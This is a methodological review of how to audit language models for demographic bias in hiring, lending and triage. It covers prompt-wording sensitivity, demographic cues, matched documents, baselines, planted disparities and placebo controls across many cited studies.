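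Gan, Dong and Li (2026), in *BiAxisBias*, asked eight models whether they agreed, yes or no, with each of 200 statements that express stereotypes. They worded the question in five equivalent ways, such as "Do you agree with this statement?" and "Is this a statement you agree with?" At temperature zero, the answer changed with the wording for 17.1 percent of the 1,600 combinations of model and statement.

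Some of those answers would have changed even if the wording had stayed the same. To measure this, Gan and colleagues asked one question three times in identical words, for 40 statements per model, and compared the results with those from three different wordings. The answer changed in 10.5 percent of cases with different wordings and in 6.3 percent with identical ones, so about three fifths of the apparent sensitivity to wording also occurred without any change in wording. The difference of 4.25 percentage points has a 95 percent interval from 0.97 to 7.47 for these eight models. Treating the models as a sample from a larger set widens the interval to between −0.53 and 8.97, which includes zero, so the result may not extend to other models.

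The wording also changed each model's overall rate of agreement, by 5 points in GPT-OSS 20B and 14 in Llama 3 70B. The ranking of the models was more stable. Four of the five wordings gave nearly the same ranking as the average of all five, while the fifth ("Taking the statement as written, do you agree with it?") reversed the order of about one pair of models in seven.

BiAxisBias measures agreement with statements rather than scores given to people, so a wording that makes a model more likely to agree raises its bias score even if the model treats all groups alike. In a matched-pair audit, that tendency would count as severity and would largely cancel out within each pair. The 17.1 percent figure therefore can't be used to estimate how often a gap between groups would change.

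The study's comparison of designs at equal cost is more useful to an auditor. Gan and colleagues also had a much larger set of answers, from 360 templates in 18 conditions. The conditions changed the task, the role, the perspective or the tone, for example by asking the model to complete a sentence or by phrasing the question indignantly. They then simulated audits that used only 200 answers per model and compared each with the average over the full set:

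| Conditions covered by the 200 answers | Average error, percentage points | Pairs of models in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.6 | 20.6% |
| 2 | 8.5 | 17.0% |
| 4 | 6.3 | 12.1% |
| 9 | 3.8 | 8.1% |
| 18 | 1.9 | 5.7% |

With 200 answers, an audit that used a single template was wrong by more than ten points on average, while one that spread the answers over every condition was wrong by less than two and needed no extra calls. Picking 200 combinations of template and statement completely at random did about as well, with an error of 1.86 points, so the improvement came from the spread rather than from careful allocation. The conditions differ far more than paraphrases do, so a single-template audit would have a smaller error if the alternatives were only rewordings.

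### Hiring emails and rankings of models

The favoured group can depend on the prompt. An, Acquaye and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*, asked five models to write an email telling a named applicant the outcome of an application. The prompt left out the outcome, so the model had to choose it. The study used 300 first names and 820 templates and produced more than two million emails. Averaged over templates, the acceptance rates of the most and least favoured groups differed by 1.6 to 3.8 percentage points, depending on the model, and Hispanic men often had the lowest rate.

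The ranking of the groups by acceptance rate changed between templates. When the prompt didn't include the applicant's qualifications, Mistral 7B accepted Black women most often (77.6 percent) and Hispanic men least often (75.5 percent). When the prompt described the applicant as "somewhat qualified", the model accepted White men most often (52.8 percent) and White women least often (42.9 percent).

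However, these reversals are not evidence about wording, because An and colleagues report results by job, education and qualification and average over the prompt phrasings. The 820 templates combine 41 job settings, four levels of qualification and only five phrasings. Breaking the emails down by phrasing would give an estimate of the gap-by-prompt variance, at least for the older models in the study.

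Hida, Kaneko and Okazaki (2025) conclude in *Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations* that the ranking of models by bias changes from prompt to prompt. In a 2024 version, Hida and colleagues used 2,016 questions about gender from BBQ, a benchmark in which a short story may or may not contain the answer. For example, a man and a woman are late for a meeting, and the question is which of them was the secretary. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information, and a model that picks the woman gets a higher bias score. Hida and colleagues used nine prompt formats, which differed in the instruction and in whether the options had capital or small letters.

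On stories that did not contain the answer, the correlation between 12 models' bias scores under two formats ranged from −0.18 to 0.77, depending on the pair of formats. With four worked examples in the prompt, the range was 0.33 to 0.95. Accuracy on stories that did contain the answer was more consistent, correlating at 0.82 or more between any two formats even without examples. A buyer could therefore trust the ranking by accuracy far more than the ranking by bias.

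Part of the instability arose because there was little real difference between the models to rank. Even with the worked examples, eight of the 12 models got only 33 to 38 percent of the answerable questions right, about what guessing among three options would give. Their average bias scores on the unanswerable questions were within about one point of zero on a scale from −100 to 100. All 12 models are also several generations old.

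### Prompts that give away the purpose of the test

A prompt can also signal that it is a test of bias. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (Gao and Kreiss, 2025) described people by a physical attribute, such as a moustache or long hair, and measured which pronoun six openly downloadable models preferred for them. Some prompts asked for the first word that came to mind, and others for the first "gendered pronoun". The paper also varied whether the prompt contained an explicit instruction or was just the start of a sentence.

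Changing the prompt in these ways moved most models' pronoun choices by about 0.5 on a scale from 0 (the same pronouns) to 1 (completely different ones). Mentioning gender generally had a larger effect than adding an instruction. The changes consistently made "they" more likely and "he" less likely. Gao and Kreiss then edited the prompts of two published benchmarks to make the subject of gender more obvious. The bias scores shifted significantly and in some cases reversed.

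Some of this change is expected, because asking for a gendered pronoun is different from asking for any word. The results don't show that the models recognised a test, and Gao and Kreiss don't claim this. Text that discusses gender openly may simply use "they" more often. Whatever the cause, the risk for an auditor is that a prompt mentioning fairness, bias or the applicant's gender may produce a smaller gap than the employer's ordinary prompt would. The main set of wordings should therefore exclude these subjects unless the employer's own prompt includes them.

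### How much of the sensitivity comes from reading the answers

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported prompt sensitivity comes from how researchers extract and mark answers. They gave seven models questions from six benchmarks in 12 differently worded templates, and marked the answers in two ways. The conventional method was to look for an exact format or compare the probabilities of the answer options. The other was to have a second language model judge whether the reply meant the same as the correct answer.

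With the conventional method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on a set of school science questions ranged from 25 to 90 percent across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When the second model marked the answers, the standard deviation was half a percentage point. For the four openly downloadable models, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On a mathematics benchmark, where the conventional software could already recognise equivalent answers, results were almost equally stable under both methods.

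This is a serious objection to some of the evidence on bias. Hida and colleagues took the most probable option letter as the model's answer, one of the methods that Hua and colleagues found unreliable. Gao and Kreiss found that counting the pronouns a model wrote gave larger shifts than comparing the pronouns' probabilities, because a small change in probability can flip the choice. Gan and colleagues repeated their calls and found that some apparent sensitivity is ordinary variation between runs.

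But the objection doesn't rule out prompt sensitivity in ratings. Hua and colleagues studied questions with right answers, where a capable model has good reason to reach the same conclusion however the question is worded. A résumé has no right answer to settle whether it scores a 3 or a 4. Even in their data, individual answers changed between templates. When people marked the replies to 50 questions per benchmark, 73 percent of the questions got the same verdict under all 12 templates, and only 52 percent did on the hardest science benchmark. Average accuracy stayed stable because gains and losses offset each other. The study didn't measure gaps between groups, and changes like these could affect a gap as small as a tenth of a point.

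Extraction errors can also make the wording appear to change the gap. Suppose a script records the first number in each reply. Under one wording the model answers "4", and under another it answers "On a scale of 1 to 5, the candidate deserves a 4". The script records every score under the second wording as 1, so the gap there drops to zero. An auditor should read a sample of raw replies for every wording, and count unusable replies by wording and group.

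### Yes-or-no answers

Changing the response format creates a different measuring instrument, so the auditor should test the format the employer uses and report results from any other format separately, without averaging across formats.

The size of a yes-or-no gap depends on the acceptance rate, as An and colleagues' figures for Mistral 7B illustrate:

| Stated qualification | Average acceptance | Highest minus lowest group | Ratio of their odds |
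|---|---|---|---|
| Highly qualified | 98.6% | 0.8 points | 1.8 |
| Somewhat qualified | 48.6% | 9.9 points | 1.5 |

The second gap is more than 12 times the first in percentage points but slightly smaller when measured by odds. An auditor who compares yes-or-no gaps across wordings should therefore report acceptance rates and odds ratios along with the gaps in points.

A forced choice can also record a view that the model's explanation does not endorse. In another part of BiAxisBias, the models had to pick an answer and explain it, and three language models judged whether the explanation endorsed the stereotype. In 31.2 percent of the responses, the choice counted as stereotyped but the explanation did not endorse the stereotype. The opposite happened in 3.0 percent. Some tasks offered only two options and no way to answer "neither", which probably accounts for part of the difference.

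### Rating one at a time and ranking side by side

Ranking four candidates removes the effect of the model's severity, because their positions always average 2.5. But one candidate can move up only if another moves down, and the model can compare the candidates directly. A group that does well when rated alone may therefore do worse when ranked.

In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) tested this with 75 hand-written appeals for financial help, covering medical costs, rent and education. Lukk gave each appeal names typical of four racial or ethnic groups and two genders, which made 600 versions. Fourteen models from seven companies rated the priority of single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked several appeals in order, and divided $10,000 among the same sets of appeals. The table compares each group with White claimants, with 95 percent intervals in brackets. A plus sign means better treatment.

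| Group | Rated alone, points | Ranked side by side, positions |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.09 (0.05 to 0.14) | No clear difference |
| Hispanic | +0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) | −0.044 (−0.090 to 0.002) |
| Asian | +0.05 (0.005 to 0.09) | −0.067 (−0.116 to −0.017) |

All three minority groups had an advantage when the models rated appeals one at a time. In the rankings, Asian claimants fell behind White ones, Hispanic claimants may have too, and Black claimants did not. The reversal is therefore clear only for Asian claimants, and it is small. Swapping neighbouring Asian and White claimants in about one set in thirty would produce a difference of 0.067 positions.

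The intervals are probably too narrow for a general claim, because Lukk's regression gives each model a random intercept but no random slope for the gap, and each task used a single base wording. By the tipping-point formula, a standard deviation between wordings of about 0.023 positions would make the Asian result nonsignificant, and one of about 0.04 points would do the same for the Black advantage in ratings. Nobody has published how much results vary between wordings for these tasks. Another test in 2026 did not reproduce the reversal.

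The design also doesn't isolate the cause of the change. The models rated appeals one at a time but ranked them side by side, so both the type of answer and whether the model saw competing appeals changed at once. Having the models rate several appeals in one prompt would separate the two.

Lukk proposes that differences in format explain why earlier audits disagree about the direction of bias. This may account for one study in which models preferred women when choosing among candidates but assigned them lower salaries when assessing candidates one at a time. Of the other audits Lukk reviews, two found an advantage for women and minorities and four found a disadvantage, even though all six presented one candidate at a time. Something else must explain that disagreement, perhaps the models, the documents or the wording.

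The money task shows that an obvious comparison can hide a gap. Some sets contained the same appeal under different names, while others paired each name with a different appeal and balanced the pairings across sets. When only the names differed by race, the median model divided the money equally every time. When the appeals differed too, it divided the money equally in 2 percent of sets. The average size of the racial gap rose from $36 to $121, and the average size of the gender gap rose from $25 to $102.

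Part of that rise may be noise. Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap regardless of its direction, so chance differences add up instead of cancelling, while equal shares contain no chance differences. Still, an auditor who shows a model both versions of a matched pair in one prompt should expect it to treat them equally, however it would treat ordinary applicants. By contrast, a ranking that forbids ties leaves the model no valid way to treat two identical appeals alike. In 13.6 percent of the sets where only gender differed, the models gave tied ranks despite the rule, and the main analysis dropped those answers as invalid. Including tied answers barely changed the racial results.

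Lukk also tried other wordings on some of the appeals. Two added a criterion, need or merit, and one was a paraphrase. Adding a criterion greatly changed how much the cause of someone's hardship affected the models' responses. In the money task, the median bonus for a claimant who had lost a job or had an accident, over one who had made a poor choice, rose from $165 to $280 with need and $381 with merit. Lukk doesn't report how the paraphrase affected the gaps between racial groups, but the responses are public, so anyone can calculate this without new model calls.

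## Vary the demographic cue and the documents

An audit can use eight wordings and still signal race only through first names. Its result describes only how the model responds to names. The model might respond differently when dialect, pronouns or memberships reveal an applicant's group, and the audit couldn't detect that.

### What a cue carries besides the group

A model never sees a person's race or gender, only words that tend to go with it. Those words carry other information too:

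| Cue | Example | What changes along with it |
|---|---|---|
| First name | Tyrone or Todd | The age and social class that the name suggests, and how common it is |
| Pronoun or honorific | "she/her", "Mrs." | Marital status, or the fact that someone chose to list pronouns |
| Explicit label | "User is a Black male" | The emphasis on group membership |
| Dialect | "I done had" for "I have had" | Grammar, formality and reading level |
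| Affiliation | A Black students' association | Experience that an employer may value |
| Past conversation | An earlier chat with the same user | Topic and length |

Some demographic cues have no counterpart for another group. An auditor can replace a distinctively Black name with a distinctively White one, but standard English is not a White counterpart to African American Vernacular English, because people of every race write it. An audit of dialect therefore compares a text that signals race with one that does not.

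### Different cues for the same group

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the choice of cue matters in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2. Its 14.8 million prompts asked, in the first person, whether to see a doctor about a symptom, what salary to request, or whether some treatment was illegal. The cue described the user rather than an applicant the model was rating, so the results apply to résumé scoring only by analogy.

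Tonneau and colleagues signalled race through names, explicit labels, dialect or past conversations. For each prompt they subtracted the answer given without any cue, which left the shift that the cue had caused. They then correlated these shifts across prompts:

| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Same group, two lists of names | 0.99 |
| Same group, two collections of past conversations | 0.92 |
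| Same group, names and explicit labels | 0.84 |
| Same group, past conversations and other cues | 0.70 |
| Same group, dialect and other cues | 0.49 |
| Same group, different kinds of cue overall | 0.66 |
| Black and White, same cue | 0.98 |

The kind of cue therefore changed the answers more than the group did. But the correlation of 0.98 doesn't show that the models treated the groups equally. Adding a line about the user's name causes a change in the answers that both groups share. And if every Black user had received a salary suggestion $1,000 lower than the matching White user's, the correlation would have been 1 despite the gap.

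The direction of the gap often depended on the cue. In eight of the nine combinations of task and model, at least two cues gave racial gaps in opposite directions with 95 percent intervals that didn't overlap. The count was the same for gender. Tonneau and colleagues compared each cue with the direction that most cues gave, and found that a single cue differed from it 32.4 percent of the time for race and 22.6 percent for gender. Dialect differed from the majority direction in six of the nine combinations and past conversations in five, while names rarely did.

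A study with more dialects and fewer names could have had a different majority direction, so the majority is not necessarily correct. Many of the gaps under names and past conversations were close to zero, so a change in their direction has little practical effect. The reversals are still a problem for any study that reports a direction based on only one cue.

Part of the disagreement arises because the cues convey more than race. The kind of cue explained 45 percent of the variance in the prompts' reading level, and reading level predicted the answers in all nine combinations. OLMo 2 never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet its gaps under dialect were the largest of any model, so it may have been responding to grammar rather than race. An applicant who writes in that dialect gets a different answer in either case, but the remedy would depend on the cause.

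*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six cues in seven models and found much higher correlations between cues, from 0.91 to 0.96. It correlated the answers instead of the shifts, and answers vary so much between questions that they hide a cue's effect, just as differences between résumés hide a group gap in a reliability coefficient.

The group differences agreed far less across cues. Weeber and colleagues tested 24 combinations of task and attribute (gender, race or age). They found significant differences in one combination when the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) gave the user's name, in 20 when users stated the attribute themselves, and in nine when the cue was past conversations written by real people. Another cue produced the same set of differences in only two of those nine. Some of the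 nine may be accidental, because each group had only five conversations, on uncontrolled topics, and the significance tests treated every response as a separate observation.

### Agreement between name lists

To check whether two name lists agree about bias, an auditor has to compute the group gap separately for each list and compare the gaps. A high correlation between the lists is not enough. Tonneau and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between three lists that had few names in common, each with 50 names for every combination of race and gender. But they also found a correlation of about 0.99 between Black and White names, so two lists of Black names agreed no better than a Black list and a White list did. These correlations mostly reflect the effect of adding any name, which cancels out of a matched pair.

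Equal gaps across the three lists would not rule out a fault that the lists share. All three favour the names most strongly associated with one race, and such names may also suggest a particular age or social class. Adding a fourth list of the same kind would not show whether they do.

The lists also differed in how clearly they signalled race. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to identify the user's race, it answered "Black" for 8.6 to 35.6 percent of the prompts with Black names, depending on the list, compared with 99.3 percent for explicit labels. With past conversations as the cue, the rate stayed below 2 percent in every model. A small gap between groups when names are the cue may therefore mean that the model treats the groups equally, or that the names signalled race only weakly. We can't tell which from the model's guesses, because it may answer "unknown" when asked about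 race and still respond to the name in other ways.

### Sample names and kinds of cue

The number of names matters because the variance of the gap includes the term 2σ²(v)/n_v. Suppose the effects of names within a group have a standard deviation of 0.05 points. Variation among names then contributes a standard error of 0.041 points to the gap with three names per group, and 0.010 points with 50. Weeber and colleagues used five names per group. Keita and colleagues used between 670 and 1,452 full names per group and put none on more than 12 résumés.

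The names should be comparable apart from the demographic group they suggest. *Who Does the Giant Number Pile Like Best* (Seshadri and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) used 100 first names for each combination of race and gender, all with the surname Williams. Names swapped within a group appeared about equally often in a large corpus of training text. An auditor should also assign names to résumés at random, so that no name is always paired with the strongest résumés.

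The next step is to check that the models recognize the cue. Keita and colleagues showed four models 504 complete résumés and asked them to identify the applicant's group. The models identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions as intended at least 98.5 percent of the time, but the Native American versions only 48 percent of the time and the White versions 8 percent. Otherwise, they mostly answered that they couldn't tell. Comparing Black and White versions in this study is therefore closer to comparing applicants whose race is evident with applicants whose race is not.

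Kinds of cue are too few and too different to treat as a random sample. It is better to treat them as fixed and report the gap for each, as Tonneau and colleagues recommend, with the range across cues instead of one pooled figure. The choice of cues should match the documents the rater will receive. If an employer removes names before scoring, the documents still contain affiliations and writing styles, and an audit based on names does not test their effect.

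A single example is not enough to represent a type of demographic cue. Keita and colleagues ended each résumé with a sentence about affiliations, and they used the same sentence for every résumé in a racial group. Differences between the groups could therefore come from that sentence's content, such as an activity that sounds relevant to the job.

### Separate names from descriptions

Across 2,484 résumés, Keita and colleagues found salary gaps of 0.98 to 2.82 percent in favour of men, depending on the model and role. But two versions of a résumé could differ in several cues at once. One might belong to Mrs. Emily Walker (she/her), an "understanding" professional and "people manager", and the other to Mr. Ryan Allen (he/him), a "technical" professional and "technical lead". The gaps between such versions don't show how much each cue contributes. An auditor can find out by crossing the cues,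 which means testing them in different combinations.

For 300 of the résumés, Keita and colleagues also built the two missing combinations, a man's name with the female-coded descriptions and a woman's name with the male-coded ones. They tested White and Black versions of these on four models. This let them measure two effects separately. The first is the change in salary when the name, honorific and pronouns become male and the descriptions stay the same. The second is the change in salary when the descriptions become male-coded and the name, honorific and pronouns stay the same. For résumés with all four answers, the two effects add up exactly to the full difference.

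| Role and model | Name, honorific and pronouns | Descriptions | Full difference | Share from the name line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter, GPT-4o-mini | −0.41% (n.s.) | 1.03% | 0.62% | Unclear |
| Recruiter, DeepSeek | 1.47% | 1.03% | 2.50% | 59% |
| Recruiter, Llama | 1.33% | 2.34% | 3.67% | 36% |
| Recruiter, Mistral | 1.19% | 2.48% | 3.67% | 32% |
| Senior expert, GPT-4o-mini | −0.19% (n.s.) | 1.49% | 1.29% | Unclear |
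| Senior expert, DeepSeek | 0.45% (n.s.) | 1.51% | 1.96% | Unclear |
| Senior expert, Llama | 1.99% | 1.68% | 3.67% | 54% |
| Senior expert, Mistral | 0.47% (n.s.) | 2.85% | 3.32% | Unclear |

Here "n.s." means not statistically significant. The descriptions raised the salary in all eight cases, and the name line clearly did so in four. Keita and colleagues conclude that where the name line has a detectable effect, it accounts for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. That range excludes the cases where the effect was small or negative. Averaged over all eight rows, the name line accounts for 0.79 percentage points of the 2.59 percent difference, or about 30 percent.

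So most of the gap in this experiment comes from wording that a recruiter could consider relevant. A "technical lead" and a "people manager" may have different jobs and pay. If real résumés describe men and women this way, the wording still matters for applicants. But a language model wrote most of these phrases and no human raters checked them, so the experiment doesn't show how large the effect would be in practice.

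Keita and colleagues also report that the gap stayed positive in all 48 versions of their analysis (a specification curve). The versions differ in which salary answers they keep, where they cap high salaries, whether they trim extreme values and how they group the results. They show that the gap doesn't depend on how the researchers processed the data, but they provide no evidence about other instructions because all 48 reuse the same answers to the same prompts.

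### Check that matched documents match

Documents that should differ only in the demographic cue sometimes differ in many other ways, particularly when a language model wrote each version. DiscrimEval, a dataset Anthropic researchers published in 2023, contains 9,450 prompts that vary a person's race, gender and age across 70 decision scenarios, such as whether to approve a loan or award a scholarship. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) sorted the prompts into 1,890 groups whose prompts should have differed only in race. After they removed the racial terms and corrected for "a" and "an", 1,729 of the groups (91.48 percent) still contained differences.

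Some of the differences are relevant to the decision. In a scenario about military recruitment, the 60-year-old woman is "elderly" if she is white, "young" if she is Black or Hispanic, and "older" if she is Asian or Native American. In a scenario about a film award, the version with a 30-year-old white man has no typing errors, while the version with a 30-year-old Native American woman has five. About a quarter of the prompts about women switch pronouns partway through. A model that rated these people differently might be responding to their race, or to descriptions that varied by race because of the model used to create the dataset.

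The 91 percent figure includes differences of any size, even a single typing error, so it doesn't show how much they distorted earlier results. To remove these differences, Christian and Mazor wrote one template for each of 65 scenarios, with slots for race, gender, pronouns and verb forms, and filled the slots to produce 520 prompts. GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B still answered more favourably for some groups than for others, and both favoured Black people even when told to ignore race. The faulty matching therefore can't explain all the bias that studies have found with these scenarios.

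A program can check the matching by deleting the cue words and testing whether the remaining text is identical. Keita and colleagues ran such a check on all 2,484 résumés. The check can't detect flawed scenarios, so someone also has to read the templates. Christian and Mazor dropped one scenario in which the gender belonged to a therapist and the race to the patient, and two in which "yes" was the bad outcome for the person. Christian and Mazor estimate that one researcher can read all 70 templates in under two hours, whereas 9,450 separate prompts are too many for most teams to read.

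### Labels that sound unusual

Texts that differ only in the group they name can still be more ordinary for one group than for another. American writers often mention that a president or chief executive is Black but seldom mention that one is White, a pattern linguists call markedness. The phrase "a White cartoonist" is therefore rarer in a model's training text than its use in a matched audit would suggest.

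*Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs* (Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues, 2026) found that models classified text about White people as negative at unusually high rates when the template stated the race. The pattern appeared in three sets of templates, and in models the researchers had trained for the task as well as models they had only prompted. An earlier version, *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models* (Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues, 2024), describes the templates, one set of which adds a racial label to neutral definitions, such as "A White cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons or comics."

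Kohankhaki and colleagues attribute this to the oddness of the label rather than a real bias against White people. This is plausible, but they didn't test it directly, for example by training a model on text that labels all races equally often. Their models are also old. In the 2024 version, the groups' rates of wrongly negative classifications differed by up to 21 percentage points in Llama 2 13B but by only 2 points in Llama 3 8B.

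If the explanation is right, an audit with explicit labels would underestimate a disadvantage for Black applicants, because the label "White" would lower the scores in the comparison group. Adding a version with no label helps reveal this. If the unlabelled résumé scores 4.2 and the White and Black versions both score 4.0, the gap between the labels is zero, but each label lowers the score by 0.2. Since readers often assume an unlabelled person is White, the unlabelled version may be the more realistic comparison.

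### Compare the cue with an irrelevant edit

A model's answer may change when a name changes because the name signals a group, or because the model reacts to almost any edit. A non-demographic baseline, which is an edit of similar size unrelated to the group, separates these explanations.

When Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions in *Compared to What?*, DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9 percent of its answers. Rewording one sentence changed 14.1 percent, so the first figure alone would make the model look more sensitive to gender than the comparison suggests.

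The irrelevant edit has to be about as large as the demographic one. When Yang and colleagues reworded 5 percent of a prompt, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer to one medical question in 6 percent of cases, compared with 14 percent when they reworded 60 percent. Repeating an identical prompt is too weak a baseline. In another of their tests, 14 of 24 effects exceeded the variation between runs of the same prompt, but only 2 of those 14 also exceeded the effect of a paraphrase.

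Seshadri and Goldfarb-Tarrant applied the same idea to hiring. They used embedding models, which represent texts as lists of numbers, to rank résumés by how closely they resembled a job advert. These systems don't follow instructions or give scores, so the results don't transfer directly to language model raters. Changing the race or gender that a name suggested pushed 46 percent of the top five résumés out of the top five, averaged over four models. Swapping one name for another from the same demographic group had a similar effect. Replacing line breaks with spaces usually had a smaller effect, but in one model, mistral-embed, it displaced 73 percent of the top five. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an expanded version of the study, reports the same ranking results.

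These figures count changes in either model or rank regardless of whom they favour, so an equal count for names and irrelevant edits doesn't rule out bias. Suppose replacing one White name with another changes a résumé's score by zero on average, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points. The average size of the change, ignoring its direction, is 0.120 points. Now suppose replacing a White name with a Black one lowers the score by 0.05 on average, with the same standard deviation. The average size rises only to 0.126, so the two swaps look about equally disruptive. Yet over 1,000 résumés, each with its own pair of names, the average fall of 0.05 has a standard error of only 0.005, so it is easy to detect.

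In the ranking study, mistral-embed was easily disturbed by formatting and also appears to have favoured men. Replacing a man's name with a woman's displaced 63 percent of the top five résumés, while the reverse change displaced 28 percent. Yang and colleagues also found a directional effect when a model classified biographies as a professor's or a nurse's. Changing the biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, even though it flipped the answer barely more often than a paraphrase did.

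The baseline therefore matters most when an audit reports what percentage of decisions a cue changed, or when it compares an edited document with an untouched one. The dialect comparison is an example of the latter, and a suitable baseline would be a rewrite in another informal style at a similar reading level. In a matched-pair audit, both documents carry a name, so general sensitivity to edits mostly adds noise that the standard error already includes. Swapping names within a group is still useful there because it shows how much the effects of individual names vary.

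A null result against the baseline can also miss real bias. On the DiscrimEval scenarios, Yang and colleagues found raw effects in two Llama models of up to one unit of log-odds in favour of Black people, enough to raise a 50 percent chance of "yes" to 73 percent. None of the 14 contrasts between groups differed significantly from the effect of a paraphrase. But there were only 70 scenarios, and a paraphrase that accidentally changes the meaning makes the baseline too demanding. Christian and Mazor's finding of bias doesn't conflict with this result, because they tested other models and looked for effects in a consistent direction.

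### Count the documents, not the prompts

Millions of prompts can come from a few hundred documents. Tonneau and colleagues' 14.8 million prompts combine names, conversations, cities and question wordings with 185 descriptions of symptoms, 197 legal situations and 100 job profiles. If the gap differs between job profiles, the precision of the salary result depends largely on those 100 profiles, and adding more names won't improve it much.

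Studies can also share documents. Keita and colleagues took all their résumés from a public collection on the data-sharing site Kaggle, and Seshadri and Goldfarb-Tarrant took 1,175 of theirs from the same collection. Agreement between studies that use this collection is weaker evidence than agreement between studies with separate documents. Nearly all the résumés Keita and colleagues used give the employer as "Company Name", so their audit can't show whether a prestigious employer would narrow the gap.

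The kind of document can change the result as well. Seshadri and Goldfarb-Tarrant also used a language model to generate 525 résumés, mostly for technology jobs. Averaged over models and shortlist lengths, changing the line breaks displaced 28 percent of the shortlisted generated résumés and 15 percent of those from Kaggle. Changing the names displaced about 32 and 25 percent, respectively. The generated résumés were more alike, so a small shift in score was enough to reorder them. An employer can instead sample its own past applications across occupations, including enough borderline ones, where a small shift in score could change the decision.

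## Run controls that show what the audit can detect

An audit with well-chosen names and documents can still mislead. It may find no gap because it was too imprecise to detect one, or find a gap that its own design created. Six checks guard against these errors:

| Check | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| Plant a disparity of known size | The audit could not have detected a real gap |
| Compare a group with itself (a placebo) | The procedure finds gaps where none exist |
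| Balance positions in lists | An advantage of being listed first looks like a group gap |
| Give every group the same documents in every subsample | A difference in quality looks like a group gap |
| Correct for the number of tests | One chance result among many looks like a finding |
| Fix an equivalence margin beforehand | A non-significant result passes for proof of no gap |

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, used all six, and one of them caught a mistake in their own study.

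### An audit of hiring, lending and triage

Lukk found a reversal in charitable appeals: minority claimants gained in ratings, but some lost in rankings. Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the same reversal occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3, Qwen3.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each domain had 12 profiles, and each profile appeared under 40 full names, five for every combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two genders. The models rated profiles from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked lists of four. Unlike Lukk, Vohra and Ravikiran allowed tied ranks.

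Before collecting data, they chose as their primary test whether the hiring gap between Black and White applicants changed direction between rating and ranking. It did not. The gaps in the two formats differed by 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval from −0.15 to 0.17. That interval includes a reversal of the size Lukk reported, so the primary test alone cannot rule one out.

The audit also included 36 planned comparisons across three domains, three formats and four groups (Black, Hispanic, Asian and female). None was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, the models rated Black applicants 0.047 points above White ones (0.002 to 0.092), about half of Lukk's 0.09. How much these results rule out depends on what the audit could have detected.

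### Plant a disparity of known size

An auditor can test an audit's sensitivity by adding an artificial gap and checking whether the analysis recovers it. Vohra and Ravikiran added four such gaps to the triage rankings. In the sizes below, 1 is roughly one rank position.

| Planted | Recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
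| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The estimates rise with the size of the planted disparities, so the analysis doesn't lose the group labels or reverse the sign. But the intervals for the two smallest disparities include zero, and the ranking penalty in dispute is only 0.067 positions. This control therefore doesn't show that the audit would have found a penalty of that size.

Estimating the smallest detectable gap from the standard error gives a similar result. A gap must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84) for the audit to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 percent significance level. The standard error for triage rankings was 0.083 positions, so the smallest gap the audit could reliably detect was 0.232 positions.

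Adding an artificial gap to the rankings tests only the analysis. An auditor can test more of the process by changing the documents, for example by giving one group an extra year of experience, to see whether the models respond to a small real difference. Neither control tests whether the models recognise the names, so that needs a separate test.

Another control is to repeat an experiment that has already found an effect. When Vohra and Ravikiran ran Lukk's charitable appeals on their five models, the models ranked Asian claimants 0.064 positions below White ones (−0.173 to 0.044) and rated Black claimants 0.193 points higher (−0.133 to 0.544). Both differences are in the published direction, but both intervals include zero, so they neither confirm nor contradict the original findings.

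### Compare a group with itself

In a placebo comparison, the auditor divides names from one demographic group into invented groups and runs the usual analysis. Any gap between the invented groups must come from chance, the individual names or a fault in the procedure. Vohra and Ravikiran built 150 placebo lists for each domain. Each list had four profiles that differed in quality but whose names all came from the same race and gender group.

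An auditor can often run a placebo test without new model calls by splitting one group's names into two sets and comparing their ratings. Ten White names, for example, can be split into two sets of five in 126 ways, and each split gives one placebo gap. These gaps vary about 1.4 times as much as chance gaps between two full groups of ten, because each set has half as many names. If the real gap between groups is well within the placebo variation, even after that variation is divided by 1.4, the choice of names alone could explain it.

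Placebos can also show whether a pattern is specific to the attribute being audited. Kong (2026), in *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval*, swapped names in professional profiles and measured which words in a search query changed their match scores. Grammatical words such as "who" and "is" responded 1.39 times as strongly as content words. When invented strings replaced the names, the ratio was 1.59. Without this placebo, the first ratio might have looked like a sign of name bias. Kong studied a search model with only five swaps per condition, so the comparison is imprecise, but it gives no reason to think the pattern is specific to names.

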